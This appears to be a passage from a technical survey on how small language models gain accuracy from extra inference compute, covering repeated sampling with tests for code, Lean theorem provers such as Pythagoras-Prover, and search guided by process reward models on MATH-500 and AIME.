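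On MBPP+, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, the 32B model's single attempt was 8 to 16 points more accurate than the 3B model's, but after 50 attempts, coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) was within 2.4 points for all the models from 3B to 32B. The larger models mostly solved the same tasks more reliably. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, where coverage after 50 attempts was 30.3% for the 3B model, 37.1% for the 7B and 42.9% for the 32B. Using the visible tests to select among its attempts already brought the 7B model to 33.7% there, so better selection could add only a few points. The rest of its gap with the 32B model comes from problems for which it wrote no correct program in any attempt.

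Better training raised that limit more than sampling did. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a later model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, solved 43.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a single attempt and no long reasoning. That is more than the 7B model solved in at least one of 50 attempts, although the newer model could write longer answers and needs about as much memory as the 32B model. A version trained to reason at length solved 51.7% with one attempt, while the ordinary version solved 53.0% with eight attempts, using similar time and energy, so neither way of using the extra compute had a clear advantage.

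Compression can leave coverage nearly intact. Galanti and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B quantised to store each weight in about one bit instead of 16. The model has too many parameters to count as small, but its weights shrank from 54.7 GB to 3.8 GB, a quarter of the space the 7B model takes. Its single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2 to 8.3 points, while its coverage after 50 attempts changed by at most 1.5 points. Two attempts were enough to match the original's single-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks. On MBPP+, two attempts fell 0.04 points short, but four were enough.

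However, on the B200 the compressed model took longer than the original to reach the same accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. With four attempts at each task, it was slower than the original's single attempt on the M3 Max but about 1.6 times faster on the M5 Pro. The LiveCodeBench scores are also a poor measure of this model's programming skill, because only about a quarter of its answers, with or without compression, contained the marked block of code that the grading software expected. Some of the gain from retrying on that benchmark came from getting the format right.

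### When nobody supplies the tests

Even without tests, a few attempts can help. Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, gave the same 7B and 32B models equal time to complete code from existing projects. The 7B model made six or seven attempts on one GPU, and the system kept the one with the highest log-probability. The 32B model made one attempt on four GPUs. The 7B model scored higher in Python, but in C# the difference was not statistically significant. The scores measured similarity to the original code, so they do not show whether either model's code worked.

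Galanti and colleagues had the 7B model, now compressed to four bits per weight, write about a dozen tests of its own for each task. The system ran every candidate program on these tests and applied CodeT, which looks for groups of programs that behave alike and tests that agree with them. This guards against a wrong test better than counting passes does. With eight attempts, the 7B model came within 1.1 to 3.9 points of the 32B model's single attempt on all four benchmarks. The speed and energy figures don't include writing and running these tests.

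The largest loss was on BigCodeBench, where accuracy after 50 attempts was 53.5% with the model's own tests and 67.9% with the visible ones. To find out why, the researchers generated 500 programs per task with the 7B model. At least one was correct for about 80% of the tasks, but on many of these a correct and an incorrect program gave identical results on all the generated tests. A perfect rule for choosing a program from those results would have reached only 61.7%, and CodeT reached 54.7%. Having the 32B model write the tests hardly helped on the two benchmarks where they tried it, MBPP+ and HumanEval+.

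### Wrong programs that pass

Human-written tests also let wrong programs through. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, a correct program always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability p + (1 − p)f. If a system retries until a program passes, the chance that this program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the tests pass one wrong program in twenty (f = 0.05). If a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time (p = 0.1), then 0.1/0.145, or 69%, of its programs that pass are correct. For a stronger model with p = 0.5, the share is 0.5/0.525, or 95%.

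More attempts make it more likely that some program passes the tests, but they do not change the share of passing programs that are correct, so the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With a limit of eight attempts, the weak model returns a correct program 49% of the time, and this approaches 69% as the limit rises. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, here 20, which takes the weak model's odds from 1:9 to 20:9 and the stronger model's from 1:1 to 20:1. Each new attempt starts again from the original odds. To raise its 69% ceiling to 95%, the weak model would need tests that pass only about one wrong program in 180.

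The ceiling is much lower for very hard problems. At p = 0.001, about 50 wrong programs pass the same tests for every correct one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then judged them with the stricter hidden tests, using at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, accuracy among accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single unfiltered attempt, so no amount of retrying with those tests could have closed the gap.

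Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because a weaker model writes more of them. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. The original tests didn't check for typical mistakes such as failing on an empty list or turning decimals into whole numbers.

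They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Their simplified description of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. For every 100 tasks, these numbers give:

| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
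| First | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Any number | 71.6 | 28.4 |

By the third attempt, almost all remaining tasks are hard, and more wrong programs than correct ones pass the tests. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. In experiments with actual samples, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the harm was smaller, the best limit for the Code Llama and Command models was much higher, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

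These results are compatible with the 7B model's success. Galanti and colleagues also used weak visible tests and strict hidden ones on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but their 7B model trailed the 32B model by only 2.5 and 8.3 points on a single attempt, so it could catch up before its accuracy levelled off. The 1.5B model in the same family could not catch up. After 50 attempts at each MBPP+ task, its coverage was 84.7%, above the 32B model's single-attempt accuracy of 77.9%, but the programs selected with the help of the visible tests were correct only 75.4% of the time.

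### What better tests change

Better tests lower f, which can help a weak model a lot. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that with a single test per problem, about 80% of a 3B model's wrong CodeContests programs passed, as did 86% of a 1.5B model's. At f = 0.8, retrying until a program passes raises the accuracy of a model with p = 0.1 only to 12%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added automatically generated tests to a sample of programming problems, which cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. By the formula, that would raise the ceiling for a model with p = 0.1 from 57% to 84%.

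Additional tests can also be wrong and reject correct programs. If they reject half of the correct programs, the odds that a passing program is correct are halved, and the system needs more attempts. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. The same program could pass on one run and fail on the next, which gives a system with 250 attempts many chances to pass by luck.

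The hidden tests that benchmarks use for grading are imperfect too. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench in a sample of 101 examples. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) collected 1,020 model-written programs that had passed the visible tests for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks, and 110 of them failed the hidden tests. But the task description often did not specify what the hidden tests required, so some of these failures may be due to an unclear description. Neither more attempts nor a proof checker can fix an unclear description, even though a proof checker brings f to zero.

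Where good tests are unavailable, the alternative is to raise p. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B invent practice problems related to a hard LiveCodeBench problem, solve them, and train on the results before attempting the original. They compared this with resampling under artificial verifiers that rejected 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the wrong programs. Self-play beat resampling at every level, and its lead grew as the verifier weakened. With no verifier, it raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The method changes the model's weights through a small training run for each problem. It failed where the original model almost never wrote a correct program.

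## A 4B theorem prover with a proof checker

Software tests sometimes pass wrong programs, which limits how far a weak model can get by retrying. Formal proof removes this limit, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4B model proved more competition theorems than a 671B model when each had 32 attempts per problem, though training explains more of that result than the repeated attempts do.

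### How Lean checks a proof

Most recent provers write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. De Moura and Ullrich describe the current version in *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language*. One theorem in the training data for Pythagoras-Prover says, in ordinary notation, that if a and b are positive real numbers with b = a + 9 and ab = 360, then 2(a + b) = 78. The proof substitutes a + 9 for b, shows that a = 15 and b = 24, and calculates 2(a + b). If a model writes that a is 16, Lean reports an error at that line and rejects the proof.

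Selecting a correct proof therefore takes almost no extra work. A system generates proofs until one passes and returns that one, so its accuracy equals its coverage. Checking does take some compute, and Leang and colleagues left about two million training examples mostly unchecked because running Lean on all of them would have taken too much.

The rules around the checker matter too, because a model could use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or replace the theorem with an easier one. Leang and colleagues count a proof only if it has no placeholders and repeats the original statement word for word. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rejects proofs that add axioms or certain local definitions, since these could get around the check.

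### The 4B model against the 671B model

The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems, ranging from school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The large model is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) beat it with an 8B model that summer, and Pythagoras-Prover followed in June 2026.

| Model | 32 attempts | Most attempts reported |
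|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |

At 32 attempts, the 4B model leads the 671B model by about nine problems. With 2,048 attempts it solves 219, two more than the 671B model solves with 8,192. Leang and colleagues copied the DeepSeek scores from *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) instead of rerunning the model. However, both teams used Lean 4.9.0 and nearly identical versions of the problems.

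The two models differ much less in compute than in size. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. It wrote about 6,750 tokens per attempt on MiniF2F, so each attempt took about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the 2N rule. An attempt by the 4B model could run to 30,000 tokens, which would take 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP plus a substantial amount for attention, so a full-length attempt might save little compute. The 4B model saves far more memory. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 8 GB, while the 671B model takes up about 1,340 GB.

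Some of these problems may have leaked into training data, so Leang and colleagues also wrote 488 altered versions of the MiniF2F problems. On these versions, the 4B model's score fell to 83.2% and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's fell to 83.6%. The small model's score fell less, though it had trained on theorems altered in much the same way.

### Attempts or training

Both models had 32 attempts, so extra attempts cannot explain why the smaller one did better. Extra attempts do raise a model's score, especially at first. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 58.6% of the problems with one attempt, 75.6% with 32 and 82.0% with 8,192. The 671B model proved 82.4% with 32 attempts, so the 7B model needed 256 times as many to come roughly level. Allowing for the 7B model's size and shorter answers, that is about 32 times as much inference compute as the 671B model used. The 671B model also gained more from extra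 attempts, with its lead growing from 3.3 points at one attempt to 6.9 at 8,192.

For the 32B Pythagoras-Prover, going from 32 attempts to 2,048 added eight problems. The last doubling, from 1,024, added one.

Better training has raised scores much more. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a 7B model that rose from 30.0% to 50.0% when it had 65,536 attempts. Less than a year later, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B beat 50.0% with a single attempt, although on a corrected version of the benchmark. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists another 7B prover that reached 67.6% in March 2025 with 25,600 attempts per problem. The 4B model scores 18 points higher than that prover with 32 attempts per problem.

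Leang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a general model from Alibaba. They took mathematics problems from public collections, had a model translate them into Lean, and had Goedel-Prover-V2-32B attempt each proof twice. Lean accepted a proof for 28% of the 852,641 statements. For many of the failures, two larger Qwen models wrote simpler problems targeting the step that went wrong, and Lean accepted proofs for 79% of these simpler problems. A third group of problems, based on competitions, brought the total to roughly 800,000 checked proofs.

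Fine-tuning on these proofs gave the 4B model a score of 79.1% with 32 attempts. A round of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on Lean's checks, helped only modestly. The researchers then had another model rewrite each theorem in five ways, for example by generalising it. The 4B model wrote proofs of the new versions and trained on them, and its score rose to 86.1%. That seven-point gain is almost twice the gain the finished model gets from 64 times as many attempts. The first version of the model was trained on checked proofs, but the later gain came largely from unchecked ones. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 of these, so the improvement did not require every example to be correct.

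Much larger models contributed to this training. Lin and colleagues made the first training set for Goedel-Prover-V2 from proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including the 671B version, and ran that version on 144 H100 chips to produce examples of corrected proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 then wrote the proofs used to train Pythagoras-Prover, so the 4B model learned indirectly from the model it beat. A team with little money can download the results only because someone else paid for the large model.

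*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) comes closer to showing what a small team can do without that help. Kripner and Straka built a prover from scratch with modest compute, and it proved 50.8% of MiniF2F with 16 attempts. They note that the stronger open provers all start from large pretrained language models.

### Using Lean's error messages

When a proof failed, Lin and colleagues gave the model Lean's error messages and asked it to repair the proof. Independent attempts don't use this information. With up to five repairs per attempt, their 32B model reached 92.7% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly more than the 92.2% it got from 8,192 attempts without repairs. Accuracy dropped markedly when they withheld the error messages, so the model was using them and not just benefiting from more tries.

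Repairs help more on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in the United States and Canada. With 32 attempts per problem, allowing up to two repairs per attempt raised the number of problems the 32B Goedel model solved from 43 to 57. With 184 attempts, it solved 86.

Leang and colleagues argue that starting a new proof works as well as repairing a failed one, because a repaired proof often keeps the original's flawed plan. In one Putnam problem about non-square numbers, the Goedel model kept patching an argument that could not work. Their 32B model solved 88 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 fresh attempts, which by their estimate took slightly less compute than the Goedel model's 184 attempts with repairs. However, that estimate counts only attention to earlier tokens. Based on the average lengths they give, the fresh attempts used about 19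 million tokens per problem and the attempts with repairs about 12 million. Since the models are the same size, the attempts with repairs probably took less compute.

### Harder theorems

Good provers are now hard to tell apart on MiniF2F. Leang and colleagues compared their two models with the two Goedel models and found that all four solved the same 203 problems and none solved another 22, half of which came from the IMO.

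PutnamBench separates the models much more clearly. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 48 of its 672 problems with 32 attempts at each and 93 with 2,048 attempts, which still left 86% unsolved. A smaller model can gain almost nothing from more attempts. Ren and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 32 to 1,024 for two DeepSeek provers, both of which reasoned before each proof. The 7B model went from 9 solved problems to 11, while the 671B model went from 22 to 49.

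The best recent small prover works interactively. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues described a 9B model that can search Lean's mathematical library, test parts of a proof and revise it over as many as 30 turns. One of its attempts can therefore include many calls to the checker, and eight such attempts are not comparable with eight complete proofs written in one go. They list these results:

| Model | Attempts | MiniF2F | PutnamBench |
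|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 32 | 82.4% | 3.3% |
| OProver-8B | 32 | 91.8% | 9.0% |
| daVinci-Prover, 9B | 8 interactive | 93.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 interactive | 95.9% | 39.7% |

The 9B model's teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Zhu and colleagues first trained the 9B model on material written largely with the help of DeepSeek-V4-Flash models, then, in a shorter stage, on about 36,000 of the teacher's successful runs. The 9B model scores within two points of its teacher on MiniF2F but almost 15 points lower on PutnamBench. It scores well above the 671B prover from 2025 on both.

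Longer attempts can also widen the gap between model sizes. On FATE-H, a set of hard problems in abstract algebra, the 9B model proved 16.7% of the problems with one attempt, and a 35B model trained the same way proved 16.3%. Zhu and colleagues then let each attempt continue beyond its limit of 200,000 tokens by condensing the older parts of the record. With this change, the 9B model proved 28.0% and the 35B model proved 42.0%, even though the 35B model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

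Another option is to leave the planning to a large model. In *Hilbert* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks a theorem into smaller claims and a specialised prover tries to prove them. *Hilbert* reports 98.4% on MiniF2F with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as the prover. But the large model generated an average of 1.9 million tokens, so this isn't really an example of a small model replacing a large one.

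### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, but the statement can be wrong. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can state a different theorem from the one they intended and get a valid proof of it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a growing collection of mathematical problems in Lean, calls such errors misformalizations and reports that its contributors have fixed 291 of them. MiniF2F has had faulty problems too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes some that could not be proved because a condition was missing.

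The checker removes the selection problem from proving, but translating problems from ordinary language into Lean brings it back. Lin and colleagues' translation model produced an acceptable Lean statement for 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier model. Leang and colleagues had a model translate each formal statement back into English and discarded those that no longer matched the original problem. This catches some mistakes, but it relies on a language model's judgement instead of a proof.

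The formal statement may also contain the answer. In the example about a and b, the prover has to show that the result is 78, while a student would have to find the number. Ren and colleagues compared the two tasks on 15 AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, answered eight correctly by majority vote over 16 samples. The 671B prover, which was given the answers, proved six with 512 attempts. A MiniF2F score therefore doesn't measure how often a model would solve the same problems from their ordinary wording.

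When every attempt fails, the user cannot tell whether the proof is beyond the model or the statement is false. Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier training set and found that over 80% were mistranslations. If any of these were false, further attempts to prove them would have been wasted. A prover can also try to prove the negation of a doubtful statement, and Lin and colleagues included negations in their training data. If the statement is true but too hard for the model, it will fail to prove either one.

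## Step-by-step search with a learned scorer: a 1B model against a 405B model

Lean rejects every wrong attempt at a formal proof. Most mathematics has no such checker, because a solution is ordinary text and the user does not know the answer. A process reward model (PRM), which scores a solution step by step, can stand in for the checker and guide a search. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used PRMs to help a 1B model solve four more of the 500 problems in MATH-500 than Llama 3.1 405B solved by answering once. Every PRM in the study was larger than the 1B model.

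### How a process reward model learns

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built two PRMs that several later experiments use. The team took Qwen2.5-Math models with 7B and 72B parameters and replaced the last part, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. They then trained both models on solutions with a label for every step.

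People can write these labels. Zhang and colleagues got about 264,000 examples from PRM800K, a public collection of human labels. Because human labelling is expensive, developers often use rollouts instead. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. Zhang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step. If three of the eight reach the right answer, the step's "soft" label is 3/8 and its "hard" label is "correct", because one success is enough. They discarded everything after the first step from which no rollout succeeded.

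This takes a lot of computation. Their largest data set had 3 million examples, and if each solution had ten steps, labelling the steps would take up to 240 million rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the work with a binary search. The program first runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, the first error must come later, and if none does, it must come earlier. In a solution of 16 steps, this finds the error with about four sets of rollouts instead of 16. PRIME, covered in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), needs no step labels because it derives step scores from labels on final answers.

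Rollouts measure whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, which differs from whether the step is correct, because a model can recover from a mistake or fail after a good step. Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. PRMs trained on 860,000 examples scored 46.5 when a 72B model had judged the steps and 40.1 when the labels came from rollouts. Training on only the 40% of examples where the judge and the rollouts agreed about the first error worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels.

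However, the PRMs that were better at finding errors were not better at choosing answers. When each PRM picked one of eight solutions by a 7B model, the PRM trained on rollouts averaged 65.9% over seven sets of problems and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. Majority vote got 66.2%. Part of the reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Choosing such a solution counts as correct, but a strict PRM may reject it. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing PRMs gave their lowest scores mostly to the final step, so these models had drifted from judging the reasoning towards judging the answer.

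### Four searches on one problem

How many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 4 or by 6? Fifteen are divisible by 4, ten by 6 and five by both, so the answer is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20. Suppose a small model writes four first steps, and a PRM gives them these invented scores:

| Branch | First step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. | 0.90 |
| B | The pattern repeats every 12 numbers, so count from 1 to 12. | 0.70 |
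| C | Fifteen numbers are divisible by 4 and ten by 6. | 0.60 |
| D | The numbers are 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on. | 0.20 |

B and C are right. A is wrong, since 12 is divisible by both, but it sounds like a textbook rule and gets the highest score.

Beam search with four beams and two continuations per step keeps the best two branches, A and B, and the model continues each twice. If the continuations of A score 0.92 and 0.88, and those of B score 0.80 and 0.40, the program keeps both continuations of A and drops B. Every remaining solution will then subtract the two multiples of 24 and answer 23.

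Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) prevents one branch from displacing the others. It splits the four first steps into two separate trees, say A with D and B with C, and keeps the best step in each. A and B survive as before, but their continuations no longer compete with each other. A's tree ends at 23. B's tree counts four numbers among the first twelve (4, 6, 8 and 12), multiplies by five and gets 20. The PRM still has to score 20 above 23 at the end, but 20 is now among the candidates.

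Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch. It repeatedly selects a branch, adds a step, lets the model finish the solution, and uses the finished solution's score to update the average for every step that led to it. Suppose one finished solution from each branch scores 0.60 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.10 for D. The search visits B next, but the model leaves out the 12, answers 15 and scores 0.45, so B's average falls to 0.65. The selection rule adds a bonus for branches with few visits, which sends the search to A. A gives 23 again and scores 0.55, which lowers its average to 0.575, and the search returns to B. One bad score does less harm than in beam search, but each visit requires generating a complete solution.

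*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) adapted particle filtering to language models. The technique has long been used to track ships and aircraft from noisy sensors. After each step, the program chooses which branches to keep by drawing at random, with replacement, as many as it had before. The chance of drawing a branch with score r is proportional to e^r. In the example, each draw picks A with probability 33%, B with 27%, C with 24% and D with 16%. After four draws, B has a 71% chance of still being in the search, and even D has a 51% chance. A branch with a perfect score is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of zero, so a single bad score rarely decides whether a branch survives.

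Real PRMs sometimes give scores as misleading as A's. In an example from *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning* (Xu, 2026), a PRM scored the first step of a wrong solution at 0.95 and the first step of the correct one at 0.52.

### What the small models scored

Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators from 0.5B to 72B with seven PRMs from 1.5B to 72B. They tried best-of-N, beam search and DVTS, mostly with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. The table compares the best combination for each small model with large models that answered once.

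| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | with PRM | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | with PRM | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | with PRM, 512 solutions | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | with PRM | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | with 7B PRM | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | with 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | with PRM | 95.2% | 83.3% |
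| GPT-4o | one answer | 74.6% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The 1B model outscored the 405B model only on MATH-500, and only with 512 solutions per problem. On AIME, with that budget, it solved three of the 30 problems, while the 405B model solved seven. The 1B model had solved five with the smaller budget, which suggests that a test of 30 problems is noisy.

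The 3B result is stronger because the 3B model was ahead on both tests, though by only two problems on AIME. The 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 beat the full R1 by about one problem on AIME but trailed it on MATH-500, although the study's abstract claims a win on both. The 7B model had been trained on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and with a single answer per problem it already scored 92.4% on MATH-500 and 63.3% on AIME.

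The gains on MATH-500 were largest for the weakest models. The 1B model rose from 26.0% to 66.2%, Qwen2.5-7B from 76.8% to 91.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 83.8% to 91.8%. The 7B model with a PRM beat the 72B model's single answer but not the 72B model with a PRM.

The best method changed with size too. Liu and colleagues called a problem easy if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts and hard if it solved it in fewer than a tenth. Below 7B, best-of-N worked best on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. From 7B to 32B, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems and beam search on hard ones. At 72B, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level. Their explanation is that large models seldom need help with individual steps, while small ones make mistakes early and need the scorer to pick the next step. Finding the best combination required an answer key, as in the experiment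 by Snell and colleagues.

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* (2024) had already shown some of this. In it, Beeching, Tunstall and Rush rebuilt the methods of Snell and colleagues with open models. With beam search, Llama 3.2 1B needed 16 solutions to match the accuracy of best-of-N with 256, and 32 to match a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B. A 3B model outperformed the 70B one. As in the original experiment, beam search did worse than best-of-N on easy problems with large budgets, and sometimes worse than majority vote. Beeching, Tunstall and Rush found that one high score could narrow the whole search tree to a single line of reasoning, so they designed diverse verifier tree search (DVTS).

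Particle filtering did better than DVTS in the experiments by Puri and colleagues. They gave each method 64 solutions per problem and used Alibaba's 7B PRM. The first four columns of figures are for MATH-500:

| Generator | One answer | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering | Particle filtering, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% | 16.6% |
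| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 23.3% |

The 7B model equalled o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on MATH-500, but solved only seven AIME problems to o1-preview's 12. Particle filtering's lead over DVTS on AIME was one or two problems for every generator, too small to show that it is better there. Xu reports later results in which the 7B model solved ten AIME problems with particle filtering and seven with beam search. Xu also reports that particle filtering led beam search by about three to four points on company finance questions and on chemistry problems, so the method also helps outside mathematics contests.

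### rStar-Math: self-training and search

rStar-Math, from January 2025, is often cited as proof that search can make a 7B model rival o1-preview. As the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, the system uses MCTS twice, first to produce training data and then to answer questions. Each step in a solution comes with Python code, and running the code checks the step. Starting from 747,000 problems, the developers used MCTS to generate solutions, trained both the 7B model and its PRM on them, and repeated this for four rounds, with millions of solutions in total. The finished system scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME.

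Liu and colleagues list scores of 78.4% on MATH-500 and 26.7% on AIME for the self-trained 7B model without any search. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an ordinary downloadable model of the same size, scores 79.8% and 13.3%. So the four rounds of training did not raise the single-answer score on MATH-500 above Qwen's, although they may have helped on AIME. Search at answering time appears to account for the remaining 12 points on MATH and about half of the AIME score. These figures come from different teams and slightly different test sets, so the split is approximate.

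Reproducing the result requires compute for both parts, and generating the millions of solutions for self-training counts as training compute.

### The scorer is bigger than the model

Liu and colleagues put inference compute at 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 405B model. By the 2N rule, these figures fit one pass through MATH-500 in which the 405B model wrote about 1,050 tokens per problem and the 3B model wrote 256 solutions of 400 tokens each. On that reading, the 3B model's figure includes no compute for the PRM, which has to read every solution.

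Reading those tokens once with a 7B PRM would add 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, bringing the total to 2.4 times what the 405B model used. If the 1B model's 512 solutions were also 400 tokens long, writing them would take about half the compute of the 405B model's answer. Scoring them with a 7B PRM would raise the total to nearly four times the 405B model's compute, and with the smallest PRM, at 1.5B, to about 1.2 times. The 405B model could also have made several attempts.

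Liu and colleagues also write that small models cut total compute, including training, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the difference in training compute between the generators, because the paper's inference figure covers so few questions. The count for the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 omits the compute that went into the full R1, even though the 7B model's training data depended on it.

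The small model still needs far less memory. At 16 bits per weight, a 1B generator and a 7B PRM together take up 16 GB, while the 405B model takes up 810 GB. But running two models is slower and more complicated than running one, and Puri and colleagues name the delay from the reward model as a drawback of their method.

A more basic problem is that much of the mathematical knowledge in these pairings may come from the PRM. Alibaba's 7B PRM was made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which gets 79.8% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem. The 1B Llama reached 59.6% with that PRM and particle filtering, and 72.2% in the best result by Liu and colleagues. Anyone with enough memory for the PRM could have skipped the search and used the model it was made from. The same applies to the Hugging Face experiment, where the PRM was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose score the 1B model matched.

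The objection is weaker when the generator is as capable as its scorer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 79.6% to 87.0% with a PRM of its own size and family. That is a real gain from extra inference, but much smaller than the headline suggests.

### When the scorer is wrong

A PRM trained on solutions from some models can fail on solutions from others. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, Liu and colleagues found that search improved steadily when the PRM came from the Qwen2.5-Math or Skywork series. With the other three PRMs, whose training data came from older models, search did worse than majority vote. Snell and colleagues avoided this problem by training a PRM on their own generator's solutions, but doing that for every new model takes a lot of compute.

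Liu and colleagues sorted the PRM mistakes they saw into four kinds: low scores for correct steps, high scores for wrong ones, errors located at the wrong step, and scores influenced by irrelevant features such as length. In one geometry problem, the generator mixed up two sides of a triangle and answered 10 instead of √51, but the PRM gave the final line a score of 0.99. In another case, the generator correctly simplified √242 to 11√2, but the score fell from 0.90 at the start to 0.46 at the end.

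The preference for short answers could make a search stop at a wrong answer. Two of the PRMs had the same base model but different training data, which averaged 237 tokens per solution for the first and 333 for the second. Searches with the second produced nearly twice as many tokens. One problem was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search with the first PRM stopped at 660, which contains the digit 6, while the search with the second kept adding digits until it reached the correct answer, 2220. Both final lines scored 0.81. Snell and colleagues had seen related failures, in which their search favoured very short or repetitive solutions.

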